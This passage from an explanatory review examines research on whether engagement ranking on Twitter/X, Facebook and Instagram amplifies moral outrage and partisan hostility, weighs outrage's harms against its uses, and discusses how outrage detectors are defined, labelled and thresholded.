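| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger the reader felt, political tweets | +0.37 |
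| Strength of political slant | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Among the emotions that tweet writers expressed, anger increased the most, especially in political tweets. Sadness and anxiety also rose, by a little over 0.2 each. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers reported more of every emotion the survey covered, including happiness. The team also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets for slant, hostility and the writer's emotions, and its labels led to the same conclusions.

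The last two rows matter most for a platform that defends its ranking by saying it gives users what they want. Participants slightly preferred the ranked selection overall, but they preferred the chronological one for political tweets. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the ranking can hold attention while choosing political posts that users would rather not see.

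The survey shows that what people say they want differs from what they do, but it can't settle which is their "real" preference. A defender of the platform could argue that people give survey answers that make them look good, since it's easy to say you don't want hostile politics, and economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. But because the two differ, a company that treats a furious reply as a request for more of the same is choosing to go by behavior over survey answers.

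The comparison gives good causal evidence about what the ranking put in the feed, because each person served as their own control. It doesn't identify which part of the formula was responsible. It covers a single month, and the company has since changed its ranking. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and none of the questions were about whether a tweet was moralized. The audit therefore supports the claim that ranking amplified anger and partisan hostility. This makes it likely that moral outrage rose too, but the audit doesn't show that directly.

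*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) also found that the ranking selected more emotional tweets than a chronological feed. It also found some political sorting. For the 51 participants on the far left, the ranking amplified messages from far-left accounts they followed by about 22%, although the plausible range is 5% to 43% because the sample was so small.

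### A feed built from what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if the user didn't, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets from the twenty or so available, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this stated-preference feed were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement feed. On those measures, asking people what they want looks like a good alternative to a classifier for moral speech, since nobody at the company has to decide which anger is legitimate.

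But hostility fell mainly because the new feed showed fewer tweets attacking the reader's own side, while tweets attacking the other side remained about as common. The feed became less partisan mostly because it showed fewer tweets from the other side. Compared with the engagement feed, it made no significant difference to how readers felt about either group. People apparently objected to hostility when it was aimed at them, so a platform that followed their wishes might give them a more pleasant feed with fewer opposing views.

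Milli and colleagues avoided much of this by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards an out-group. The feed then contained much less hostility and didn't favour the reader's own side more heavily. This version does require judging content, but only to choose between posts the user values equally. Both versions were simulations that the team had not planned in advance, and they drew on a very small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had already picked. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

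### Whose values X's ranking favours

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether X's ranking favours posts that express the values its users hold. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured values using Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which groups 19 values that people in different cultures recognise into four clusters. These are conservation (tradition, security and following rules), self-transcendence (caring for others and for nature), openness to change, and self-enhancement.

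The team trained a language model on human judgements and used it to label the values in each post. They then tested which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked "For You" feed. Because the test covered only followed accounts, posts by strangers couldn't account for the result. The ranking favoured conservation most strongly (coefficient 0.133) and openness to change slightly (0.034). It demoted self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence (−0.054).

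To see whether this suited users, Epstein and colleagues compared how each participant ordered the values by importance with how strongly the ranking amplified them. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and −1 the reverse. The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, at 0.30, with no difference between the parties. The amplification ran slightly against users' values, at −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found the same gap between the parties, but the Republican figure was 0.04, so the ranking may be close to neutral for Republicans while it runs against Democrats' values.

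These correlations describe how the ranking shifts a feed. The pool of posts already leans towards the reader's values, so the correlations don't mean that the average feed is full of posts its reader finds repugnant. A feed that only confirmed those values would have its own problems, as the stated-preference feed on Twitter suggests. A post can also express a value without being moralized. For example, someone sharing a grandmother's pudding recipe may express tradition without accusing anyone.

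Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on party and action. The correlations for replies were much closer to zero, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. People often reply to object, and in the 2023 documentation a predicted reply carried far more weight than a like. If Democrats reply to posts they disagree with, the ranker may learn to show them more such posts, and they may reply to those too.

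This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The team recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Only 6.8% of these, or about 65, were replies, and they were divided between two parties. The evidence is also correlational, because nobody changed the weight on replies to see whether the mismatch went away. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data. They also found that the posts with the most engagement across X as a whole expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so Democrats might see a mismatch even if they never replied.

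### An experiment with a ranking that learns from its users

A laboratory experiment can more directly test the feedback loop between ranking and reactions. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site whose ranking changed as people used it. For each of four topics (gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change), visitors saw ten articles about one event, two from each of five positions from strongly left to strongly right. They clicked on one article and then said whether they would like or share it.

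The team first measured ordinary behaviour by showing 432 people fixed lists of articles in random order. Each step up the list made a click about 9% more likely, so an article in first place was roughly twice as likely to get a click as the same article in tenth. People preferred articles that matched their own politics. Nearly half of those with the strongest views said they would like or share the article they had clicked, compared with 30% to 40% of moderates and centrists.

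In the main experiment, the team randomly assigned 1,534 people to one of two rankings for each topic. In the neutral version, everyone saw the same list, and each click earned the article one point. In the other version, left-wing, centrist and right-wing visitors had separate lists, and a like or share earned the article another 100 points. Each list developed over about 250 visits, and later visitors saw the order that earlier ones had produced.

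The second ranking raised clicks on extreme articles from the visitor's own side by about 20% among both left-wing and right-wing visitors. Across all visitors, clicks on articles matching their own position rose by 13%. Centrist news lost most of the clicks that these articles gained. Centrist articles were the most popular in the neutral lists, with an average rank of 2.4, but fell to 5.5 in the right-wing lists, while strongly right-wing articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2. The most partisan visitors had pushed their favourite articles up the list, and less partisan visitors then clicked on the articles at the top.

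Random assignment makes this a causal result, but D'Ignazi and colleagues changed personalization and the reward for engagement together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the 20% came from each. In their simulations both contributed, and personalization had the larger effect on the gap between left-wing and right-wing readers' clicks. The results also varied by topic, with no significant rise in extreme clicks for climate change and no rise in polarization for gender policies. Each version had only three lists per topic, too few to test for differences between whole lists, so the statistical tests used individual clicks and smaller groups of clicks.

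The experiment measured clicks on news from outlets with a known political position. It did not measure moral language, and an article from a strongly right-wing outlet may be dry. It is relevant to moralized content because a ranking can make a minority's enthusiasm look like general popularity. If people who are outraged about a subject react more than everyone else, the same process would move the posts that outrage them up the ranking, even if most readers were indifferent at first.

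### The motivation, attention and design model

Brady and colleagues proposed the motivation, attention and design (MAD) model in 2020 to explain why people react so readily to moral-emotional posts. In their model, ranking plays a secondary role: people have their own reasons to share such posts and tend to notice them, and the platform's design strengthens both tendencies.

The motivation to share moral-emotional content comes mainly from group identity. When people see their group under attack, condemning the attackers makes their side look better by comparison and shows other members that they are loyal. An attack from outside should produce outrage and contempt, or gratitude towards someone who defended the group, as when Democrats thanked Christine Blasey Ford for testifying against Brett Kavanaugh. Bad behaviour by the group's own members should produce guilt or shame. The model therefore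 predicts that people with strong political identities will share the most moral-emotional content, particularly when their side feels threatened.

The evidence about attention comes from a laboratory task in which words flash past quickly. People usually miss a word that comes just after one they were looking for, but they missed moral and emotional words less often than neutral ones. Tweets containing the words that people noticed best in the laboratory also had more retweets. The laboratory finding comes from an experiment, though with a small set of words, and the retweet finding is only a correlation. Attention can also fade. Brady and colleagues mention Upworthy, a site that became famous for attention-grabbing headlines and later lost millions of readers.

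A platform's design includes much more than its ranking. A typical Twitter user in the studies Brady and colleagues cite had about 700 connections, compared with the 150 or so people someone knows personally. Users therefore address a crowd that may be united mainly by its politics. They communicate through a screen, which makes them think of themselves less as individuals, and they see an exact public count of how many people approved. These features would remain if the platform switched to a chronological feed. Ranking adds a filter that selects the posts each person is most likely to react to.

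The model allows for large differences between speakers. In the 2016 presidential campaign, each moral-emotional word in Donald Trump's tweets was associated with 27% more retweets, compared with 2% in Hillary Clinton's. Both candidates used the same platform in the same year, so the platform's design alone can't explain the gap. Their followers may have had different norms about condemning opponents, which is one of the conditions emphasised in the model.

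### How likes and shares teach people to express outrage

The MAD model also predicts that people who get likes and shares for expressing moral emotion will express more of it. In 2021, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested this for outrage, using 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. They found that users whose outrage had brought them more likes and shares were more likely to express outrage later, a pattern psychologists call reinforcement learning.

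The Twitter data can't prove that likes led people to express more outrage, because a growing scandal could bring someone both more likes and more to be angry about. The team therefore ran two experiments, with 240 people in total, in a simulated social network where they controlled the feedback. Participants again expressed more outrage when it earned approval, though this causal evidence comes from a simulation rather than from Twitter itself.

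People also copied what was normal around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, users expressed it more and paid less attention to the likes they received. Ranking outraged posts lower might therefore discourage someone whose friends rarely post that way, but have little effect on someone in a community where everybody does. Brady and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that people may come to find a rewarded behaviour satisfying in itself, in which case they would carry on after the rewards stopped.

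Neither the Twitter data nor the experiments varied the ranking, so the link to ranking is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a post that reaches more people collects more likes. Suppose an author usually gets 10 likes from 500 readers. If the ranker shows an angry post to 1,500 readers and the same 2% like it, the author gets 30 likes. Readers were no keener on the angry post, but the author sees only that its likes tripled, so the effect of the ranking looks like greater approval from other people.

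Platforms could interrupt this process without classifying anyone's speech. Brady and colleagues proposed removing the counts that show people exactly how much approval each of their posts has received. They called the change dramatic and suggested testing it.

### Whether ranking changes what people post

If enough authors learn in this way, the posts available to everyone will change. Clementson (2026) makes this argument about engagement ranking in general in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the *HKS Misinformation Review*. Most research examines whether a ranked feed changes its readers, and the results conflict. Feed changes on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 had no measurable effect on several political attitudes, but *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that X's feed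 shifted some opinions. Clementson argues that ranking could do serious damage even if readers' beliefs hardly moved, because it rewards some messages over others and people learn from this what to post.

He describes ranking as a "selection environment", by analogy with evolution. The analogy suggests that posts could become angrier overall without anyone learning to change their style, if calm authors get little response and give up while angry ones gain followers and post more.

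Clementson's commentary is about misinformation and presents no new data, so it is only a hypothesis when applied to moral outrage. Some evidence supports parts of it. Chan and colleagues cite research by Gurjar and colleagues, who found that after a post made people suddenly popular, they posted more often and made their later posts resemble it. Together with the work on outrage and likes, this makes it plausible that people adapt what they post. It doesn't show how much of the outrage on any platform exists because of the ranking. Elections, scandals and professional campaigners also affect what people write, and they would exist without a ranker.

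The supply-side argument also implies that the audits may understate the ranking's effect. A chronological feed is a fair baseline only if the ranking hasn't affected it. But users tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and those accounts may have learned to write posts that rank well. Both would make the chronological feed angrier, and so shrink the measured difference between the two feeds. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the ranking's long-term effects on content may be larger than the ones they found.

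Switching a few thousand readers to a different feed can't show whether ranking changes what authors post, because the authors they follow still write for everyone else. A proper test would give entire communities, authors and readers together, different rankings for months and compare what each community posts. Outside researchers can use a browser extension to change what a volunteer sees, but only a platform can change who sees an author's posts.

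## Weighing the harms of moralized posts against their uses

Reaching many people is not harmful in itself, so a platform that wants to demote a viral post has to say what damage it does, whether the post is news of a police killing or a rant about the other party's voters. Critics of moralized posts mainly allege that they make people dislike the other party, mislead them about how angry everyone else is, help misinformation spread, and upset readers. The evidence is best for the claim that these posts mislead people about others' anger. The largest experiments found no support for the claim that they increase dislike of the other party, though they tested it only indirectly. Moral anger also has uses, such as exposing abuses and recruiting people to act against them, and researchers disagree about how well it works online.

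### The 2020 election experiments

The largest tests took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics ran them with researchers from Meta, which owns both platforms. Meta could reject a proposal only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an account by Princeton's school of public affairs (SPIA).

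The teams changed people's feeds in three ways. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) removed every reshared post. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) moved down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, whether or not it was about politics.

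| Change to the feed | Participants | Period | What people saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | October to December 2020 | More political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, less uncivil content on Facebook |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Three months in 2020 | Much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources |
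| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 24 September to 23 December 2020 | 36.2% of views from like-minded sources, against 53.7% in the control group |

None of the three changes had a measurable effect on polarization. Nyhan and colleagues had a large enough sample to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.02 standard deviations among their participants. They could also rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of eight kinds of attitude, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They also compared subgroups, such as people with more or less extreme views, and found no significant effect in any of 272 estimates.

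Participants partly offset the change. Those who saw fewer posts from like-minded sources were more likely to react to the ones they did see and less likely to react to posts from the other side.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of the platform to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the team could measure the effects of both starting and stopping use of the ranked feed. About 85% said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed.

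Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved some opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not significantly change any of these opinions. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

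Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranking keeps affecting users after it is removed. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. If something similar had happened to Facebook users before 2020, removing the ranking for three months would reveal little about its earlier effects. This explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture.

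This is a good reason to distrust null results from switching a ranking off, at least for opinions on policy and current events. It does less to explain the null results for affective polarization, which also didn't change on X when people switched the ranking on.

### Why the null results don't settle the question

In all of these experiments, the researchers changed feeds in bulk rather than selecting posts for their moral content, so the number of hostile posts changed only as a side effect. In the study by Nyhan and colleagues, participants with an unaltered feed saw about 8.4 uncivil posts a day, and those with the altered feed saw about 7.2. A difference of about one post a day is a weak test of whether uncivil posts make people hostile, let alone whether moral outrage does. The chronological feed on Facebook also reduced uncivil content, but it added political content, and the effects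 of the two changes could have cancelled out.

Political posts were also rare on Facebook, where they made up 6.9% of what the median user saw. On X they made up 46.5% of the chronological feed and 50.2% of the ranked feed that Gauthier and colleagues examined. A null result on Facebook is therefore weak evidence about a more political platform. The experiment on X is limited in a different way, because its two feeds contained similar amounts of politics. The ranked feed did show posts from news organizations 58% less often than the chronological feed, and posts from political activists 27% more often. Activists probably moralize more than news organizations do, but the team labelled posts by political leaning and account type, not by moral language.

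Seven weeks or three months is also a short time for someone who has used a platform for ten years and gets most of their news elsewhere. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their design can't capture effects that built up over years. They add that increasing people's exposure to like-minded sources might do more harm than reducing it would do good, but for ethical reasons they tested only the reduction.

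Finally, the experiments changed individual feeds, not whole networks. As Milli and colleagues point out, the Meta studies therefore missed any effect that works by changing what people post. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) expect a ranking change to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopts it, partly because authors would then have different incentives. Nobody has shown this in a field experiment.

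These objections mean that the harm could exist despite the null results, but they aren't evidence that it does. Experiments that move posts because of what they express provide better evidence, and Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found an effect in one, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023) offer a rival explanation for online hostility in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*. They traced every major shift in political hostility on Twitter during the 2020 election year to an offline event, which the most hostile networks then magnified. On this account, a ranker could reduce the amplification but not prevent the offline events that set off the hostility.

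### Whether affective polarization damages democracy

Even if moralized posts make people dislike the other party, it's not obvious how much this matters. Stray and colleagues make the usual case for concern. Ordinary disagreement is part of democracy, but they cite research suggesting that strong loyalty to one's own side and hostility to the other make people less tolerant and trusting, weaken their support for democratic norms, make compromise harder, and can lead to political violence.

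The political scientists David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood challenged this in 2023. In experiments, they changed how people felt about the other party and found no matching change in support for democratic norms or in willingness to hold their own side's politicians to account. Much of the earlier evidence was correlational, and something else, such as strong partisanship, could produce both the dislike and the undemocratic views. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find limited evidence linking affective polarization to undemocratic norms or violence. Their own reranking experiment slightly lowered affective polarization and had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence, though such a small reduction might not have produced a detectable change even if the link is real.

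Defenders of the usual view can reply that briefly warming someone's feelings in an experiment doesn't undo decades of hostility, and that weaker support for democratic norms is only one possible harm. People who despise the other party may refuse to work with its supporters or live near them, and many would count that as bad in itself. But some dislike is reasonable. Someone who rates a party 10 out of 100 because it voted to take away their rights isn't obviously mistaken, and a platform that tries to raise that rating is taking a position on whether they should feel that way.

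A platform concerned mainly with democracy could directly target posts that support political violence or undemocratic practices, two of the components of AAPA, without relying on this disputed link.

### False beliefs about how angry other people are

Readers tend to think that people who post about politics are angrier than they are. Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023) describes a study led by William Brady, who also led the original work on moral contagion. His team used machine learning to find people who had just tweeted about American politics with high or low outrage, and asked them within 15 minutes of the tweet how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing it. Another 650 people later read the tweets and judged how the writers had felt. These readers saw more outrage than the writers had reported, but judged happiness more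 accurately.

The team then gave people artificial feeds with either more outraged or more neutral political tweets. Those who saw the outraged feed thought the average user was more outraged, basing this mainly on a few especially angry tweets. They also considered new outraged posts more appropriate for the platform. If people adapt to what they think is normal, they could post more outrage themselves as a result.

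Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some of the data in the first three of the original paper's five studies. He corrected it and still got all the reported effects. This shows that the error didn't produce the results, but it isn't a replication because he used the same data.

The comparison between authors and readers depends on what the authors said about themselves. Some may have calmed down by the time the researchers contacted them, or may not have wanted to admit how angry they had been. The feed experiments don't have this problem because the researchers controlled what people saw. They show that the mix of posts in a feed can change what readers believe about everyone else. The election experiments could not show as much about hatred. But the feed experiments used artificial feeds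 and measured beliefs soon afterwards, so the effect may be smaller on someone who also talks to neighbours and colleagues.

The false impression comes from who posts as well as from ranking. Jay Van Bavel, a co-author of the moral contagion studies, told the Sustainable Media Center in *The Funhouse Mirror* (2026) that about 10% of accounts in the US produce 97% of political posts, and that these accounts belong disproportionately to people with extreme views. A chronological feed would draw on the same accounts. Brady thinks platforms could restrict the most extreme content without losing much engagement, since a small minority posts much of it. But engagement could still fall substantially, because a few people's posts can attract reactions from many others.

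### Misinformation

Killian McLoughlin and colleagues argued in 2024 that misinformation spreads by provoking outrage. If so, labeling outrage might help a platform limit false news without checking every claim. The letter *Outrage is motivated and nuanced* disputes how general the finding is. In some of McLoughlin's studies, outrage predicted more sharing of trustworthy news than of misinformation. Other emotions were also usually better than outrage at predicting who would share misinformation without reading it.

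Even when outrage helps false stories spread, it can be a poor way to identify them. Demoting posts that express outrage reduces misinformation's share of the feed only if false posts express outrage more often than true ones. Suppose a feed contains 100 false news posts and 900 true ones, and half of each group express outrage. The ranker would demote 50 false posts and 450 true ones, and misinformation would still make up 10% of the posts that weren't demoted. If 80% of the false posts and 40% of the true ones expressed outrage, that share would fall to about 4%, but the ranker would demote 360 true posts along with 80 false ones.

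The experiment on reshares shows the risk of this kind of shortcut. Removing reshared posts, which people often blame for misinformation, reduced the amount of news from untrustworthy sources but also left participants knowing less about the news. Guess's explanation, as reported by Princeton SPIA, is that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so resharing leaves people better informed on balance. The team was less sure that the loss of knowledge would extend to all Facebook users. Reducing exposure to misinformation also doesn't necessarily correct beliefs. In an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, posts from sources that repeatedly shared misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55% of views, with no measurable effect on belief in false claims.

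Platforms can also target false claims directly. X's Community Notes attaches a correction to a post when contributors who usually disagree find the correction helpful, and studies have found that these notes substantially reduce reposting. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts and found no overall change in how many misleading posts they published after a correction. The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading before a correction posted about 10% more afterwards.

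### Distress, and people who stop posting

Readers do feel worse in the moment. The 2023 audit of Twitter found that tweets from the ranked feed made people angrier than those from the chronological feed, and the review *Morality in the anthropocene* reports that people feel stronger outrage at wrongs they learn about online than at those they witness in person. This is probably because the wrongs people hear about online are more extreme. The review compares these wrongs to fast food, which appeals to a taste that developed when rich food was scarce.

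There is less evidence of lasting distress. Stray and colleagues cite a study that surveyed people repeatedly during their daily lives and linked Twitter use to lower short-term wellbeing. The study was correlational, and people may open the app because they already feel bad. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing from switching X's ranking on or off, and Stray and colleagues found none in their reranking experiment, in which some participants had outraged posts moved down. Being upset is also sometimes the right response to news, such as a report of abuse in a care home, and platforms shouldn't count it as an improvement if readers feel nothing.

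The targets of outrage may have a stronger complaint. Brady and Crockett, in *How Effective Is Online Outrage?*, cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey that found one in four Black Americans had faced racial harassment online. They also report that 27% of US adults had held back from posting after seeing others harassed, and that 13% had left social media. These figures describe harassment, though, and most outraged posts don't harass anyone. A rule against harassment would address this harm more directly than a rule about moral anger.

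### What moral anger is good for

Moral anger draws attention to a wrong and can bring people together to oppose it. Fear of other people's anger may also stop someone from doing wrong. Penn State's *Does putting the brakes on outrage bottle up social change?* describes a 2018 review in which the psychologists Victoria Spring, Daryl Cameron and Mina Cikara defended outrage on such grounds. They argued that moral psychologists had concentrated on the immediate effects of expressing outrage, which are often unpleasant. Psychologists who study relations between groups had studied longer-term effects and found that anger can lead to collective action.

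In one study, women read that most men hold hostile sexist beliefs. Those who became angry were more likely to say they would join collective action for equal pay, and to take part in political action later. The study is unusual in this debate because it links anger to what people actually did. It doesn't prove that the anger caused the action, because the women who got angriest may already have been the most committed.

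The evidence on enforcing norms is more mixed. People who join a crowd of angry replies to a racist or sexist comment often come across badly to observers, even though the comment deserved criticism. Cameron accepts this but says viral blaming has sometimes led to positive change over time, but studies of first impressions would not detect such change.

In Scientific American's *Can Outrage Be a Good Thing?*, Spring argues that treating anger itself as misconduct shifts attention from the original wrong to the person who complained about it. She thinks this hurts marginalized people most. People perceive Black women, for instance, as expressing inappropriate anger more often than other groups do. A platform that demotes outrage could automate that judgement, especially if its detector makes more mistakes on protest speech from some groups than from others.

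### The case against online outrage

In their reply to the review, Brady and Crockett said that outrage can do good but has more downsides than upsides online. Their first argument is that anger makes people want to act, but also makes them worse at weighing risks and long-term consequences, and quicker to blame others and oversimplify. A movement needs both motivation and judgement, so an angrier movement could be larger but less effective.

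They also argue that outrage becomes less useful as a signal when it is easy to express. If people get angry in public only about serious wrongs, their anger helps others decide which cause to join. If they do it many times a day, others can no longer use their anger to tell serious causes from trivial ones. When the paper was written, US authorities were still holding 245 migrant children apart from their parents, while many people were outraged that Donald Trump had called a woman "Horseface" in a tweet.

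Their third argument is that outrage can silence people as well as give them a voice. They point to the actor Leslie Jones, who left Twitter after a campaign of abuse against her as a Black woman cast in a Ghostbusters film. If harassment drives marginalized people away, the outrage that remains mostly reflects the views of those with more power.

Brady and Crockett agree with the other side that outrage motivates collective action, and that people often use calls for civility to protect unjust arrangements. The two sides disagree mainly about whether social media makes outrage less effective. Neither had much direct evidence on this. The research on anger and judgement wasn't about online campaigns, and the Horseface example doesn't show that people would have done more for the children without the tweet. Brady and Crockett called for studies that track whether people who post also act,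 for example whether those who tweeted about the March for Our Lives, a protest against gun violence, went on to attend it.

Spring, Cameron and Cikara replied in *Asking Different Questions about Outrage* (2019). In her Scientific American article, Spring asks when outrage leads to social change and when it leads to destruction, because she thinks an emotion is neither good nor bad in itself. She says researchers don't yet know which conditions produce which result. That makes it hard to justify a general rule for or against outrage.

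Later evidence partly supports both sides. On Change.org, outrage drew attention to petitions, but that attention didn't always lead to signatures, much as Brady and Crockett would have predicted. Attention can still matter to a campaign, since a petition may embarrass a company before many people have signed it. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* cites research on government-run petition sites in Korea and the United Kingdom, where condemning other people's morality shaped participation but also increased polarization. Van Bavel, who began studying social media as an optimist around the time of the Arab Spring, now thinks that positive mobilization happens but is rare. This is an expert's opinion, not a measured rate, and even rare successes may be very valuable if some of them expose serious abuse.

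### When moral content is a sound target

Demoting moral content makes sense only if the content itself causes the harm. If an election or a shooting makes people both post angrily and dislike the other party, hiding the posts will leave most of the dislike in place. Researchers can test this by changing how many such posts people see while keeping the rest of the feed as similar as possible. The test has to use the kind of post the platform plans to demote, because a result for attacks on the other party's supporters doesn't show what happens when a ranker demotes posts expressing anger at a polluting company.

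The label also has to fit the harm better than the alternatives do. In the four-post feed from the start, an outrage label would cover both post A, on police abuse, and post B, on the other party's voters. Only B is likely to increase hostility towards ordinary supporters of a party, so a platform worried about hostility should use a label for partisan animosity. An outrage label best fits a different harm, the false impression that everyone is furious. Even then, the experiments suggest that a few very angry posts create most of that impression, so a platform could limit how many of them appear close together and leave other posts alone. It would have to choose which of the very angry posts to keep, and could reasonably keep A.

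Finally, a platform has to measure what people lose when it acts on moralized posts. The researchers who removed reshares from feeds found that people knew less about the news only because they had tested people's knowledge of it. A team testing a rule against outrage should also check whether true reports of wrongdoing still reach people, whether petitions still collect signatures, and whose posts lose their audience. If the team measured only feelings towards the other party, it could bury a true report of abuse by that party's officials and count the resulting warmer feelings as a success.

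## Building a detector and finding whose moral judgements it encodes

A platform needs software that can find outraged posts before it can measure them or move them in the feed. Published detectors are fairly good at distinguishing posts with moral content from those without it. But most posts in an ordinary feed have no moral content, so at the accuracy found in a recent Oxford comparison, about three in four flags could be mistakes. Better models will remove some of these errors, but they can't remove disagreement among the people who label the examples. A model that learns the labels well also learns whatever political and cultural assumptions the labellers shared.

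### From a definition to a threshold

Small differences in a definition change which posts count as outrage. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration directed at people who violate ethical values or standards. One of its examples, "Plagiarism sickens me because its motive is vanity," condemns a practice but doesn't blame a particular person or ask for punishment, so it might not meet the three-part definition that Brady and colleagues gave their labellers. A developer has to settle such cases in written instructions, or each labeller will settle them differently.

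Labelling instructions usually need several drafts. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues ran two pilot studies with 40 crowd workers each and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Across the attributes they tried, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 with the first definitions and from 0.12 to 0.43 with revised ones. For the main dataset, the team hired a small group, trained them together and met them every week to discuss difficult comments. Alpha for moral outrage was 0.53, compared with 0.30 in an earlier dataset from crowd workers who had no such discussions. These are different datasets, so the discussions may not explain the whole gap.

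Experience also affects what labellers count as moralizing. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people, ranging from the project leader to student assistants, judged whether each of 150 passages moralized. The experts agreed with each other most. The results suggest that familiarity with the task leads people to find more moralization, because the everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than the researchers' definition. A detector trained on expert labels may therefore flag posts that most users wouldn't call moralizing.

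A developer can use the labels to fine-tune a model, adjusting it until its output matches them as closely as possible. Or they can write the definition into a prompt for a general language model and use the labels only to check the answers. Either way, the developer needs to check the detector on labelled posts that weren't used to build it, ideally from the feed where it will run. Teams sometimes skip this step. In the 2024 field experiment by Stray and colleagues, one ranker used a prompt that asked GPT-4o-mini how valuable and engaging Republicans and Democrats would find a post, and the team did not systematically validate the answers.

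Most detectors return a score, so someone also has to choose the threshold above which a post counts as moralized. Another ranker in the same experiment added a post to people's feeds only if GPT-4o scored it below 0.66 for outrage. Team members set the thresholds by looking at posts with different scores and deciding which were suitable, so the cut-off reflects their judgement as well as the definition in the prompt. That definition was also broader than moral outrage. It covered any post that "provokes outrage, resentment, or strong negative emotion", so a calm report of a massacre could qualify.

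### How three methods handle the same posts

A dictionary method counts words from a list, a fine-tuned classifier applies patterns learned from labelled examples, and a prompted language model uses a written definition. Three invented posts about the night shelter show how they differ. The dictionary column uses the moral-emotional words from the 2017 retweet study, which include "hate" and, according to Burton and colleagues, "kill" and "compassion". The other two columns show expectations, not test results.

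| Post | Dictionary | Fine-tuned classifier | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemns: "I hate what these six councillors did. Closing the night shelter in January will kill people." | Two moral-emotional words | Probably flags it | Probably flags it |
| Quotes: "A resident told the council, 'I hate what you did, and it will kill people.' The shelter closes on Friday." | Two moral-emotional words | May flag it, unless the training examples included quotations | Can leave it alone if the prompt asks whose view the post expresses |
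| Sarcastic: "Closing the night shelter in January. Such compassion from our six councillors." | One moral-emotional word, a positive one | May miss it | Has the best chance of catching it |

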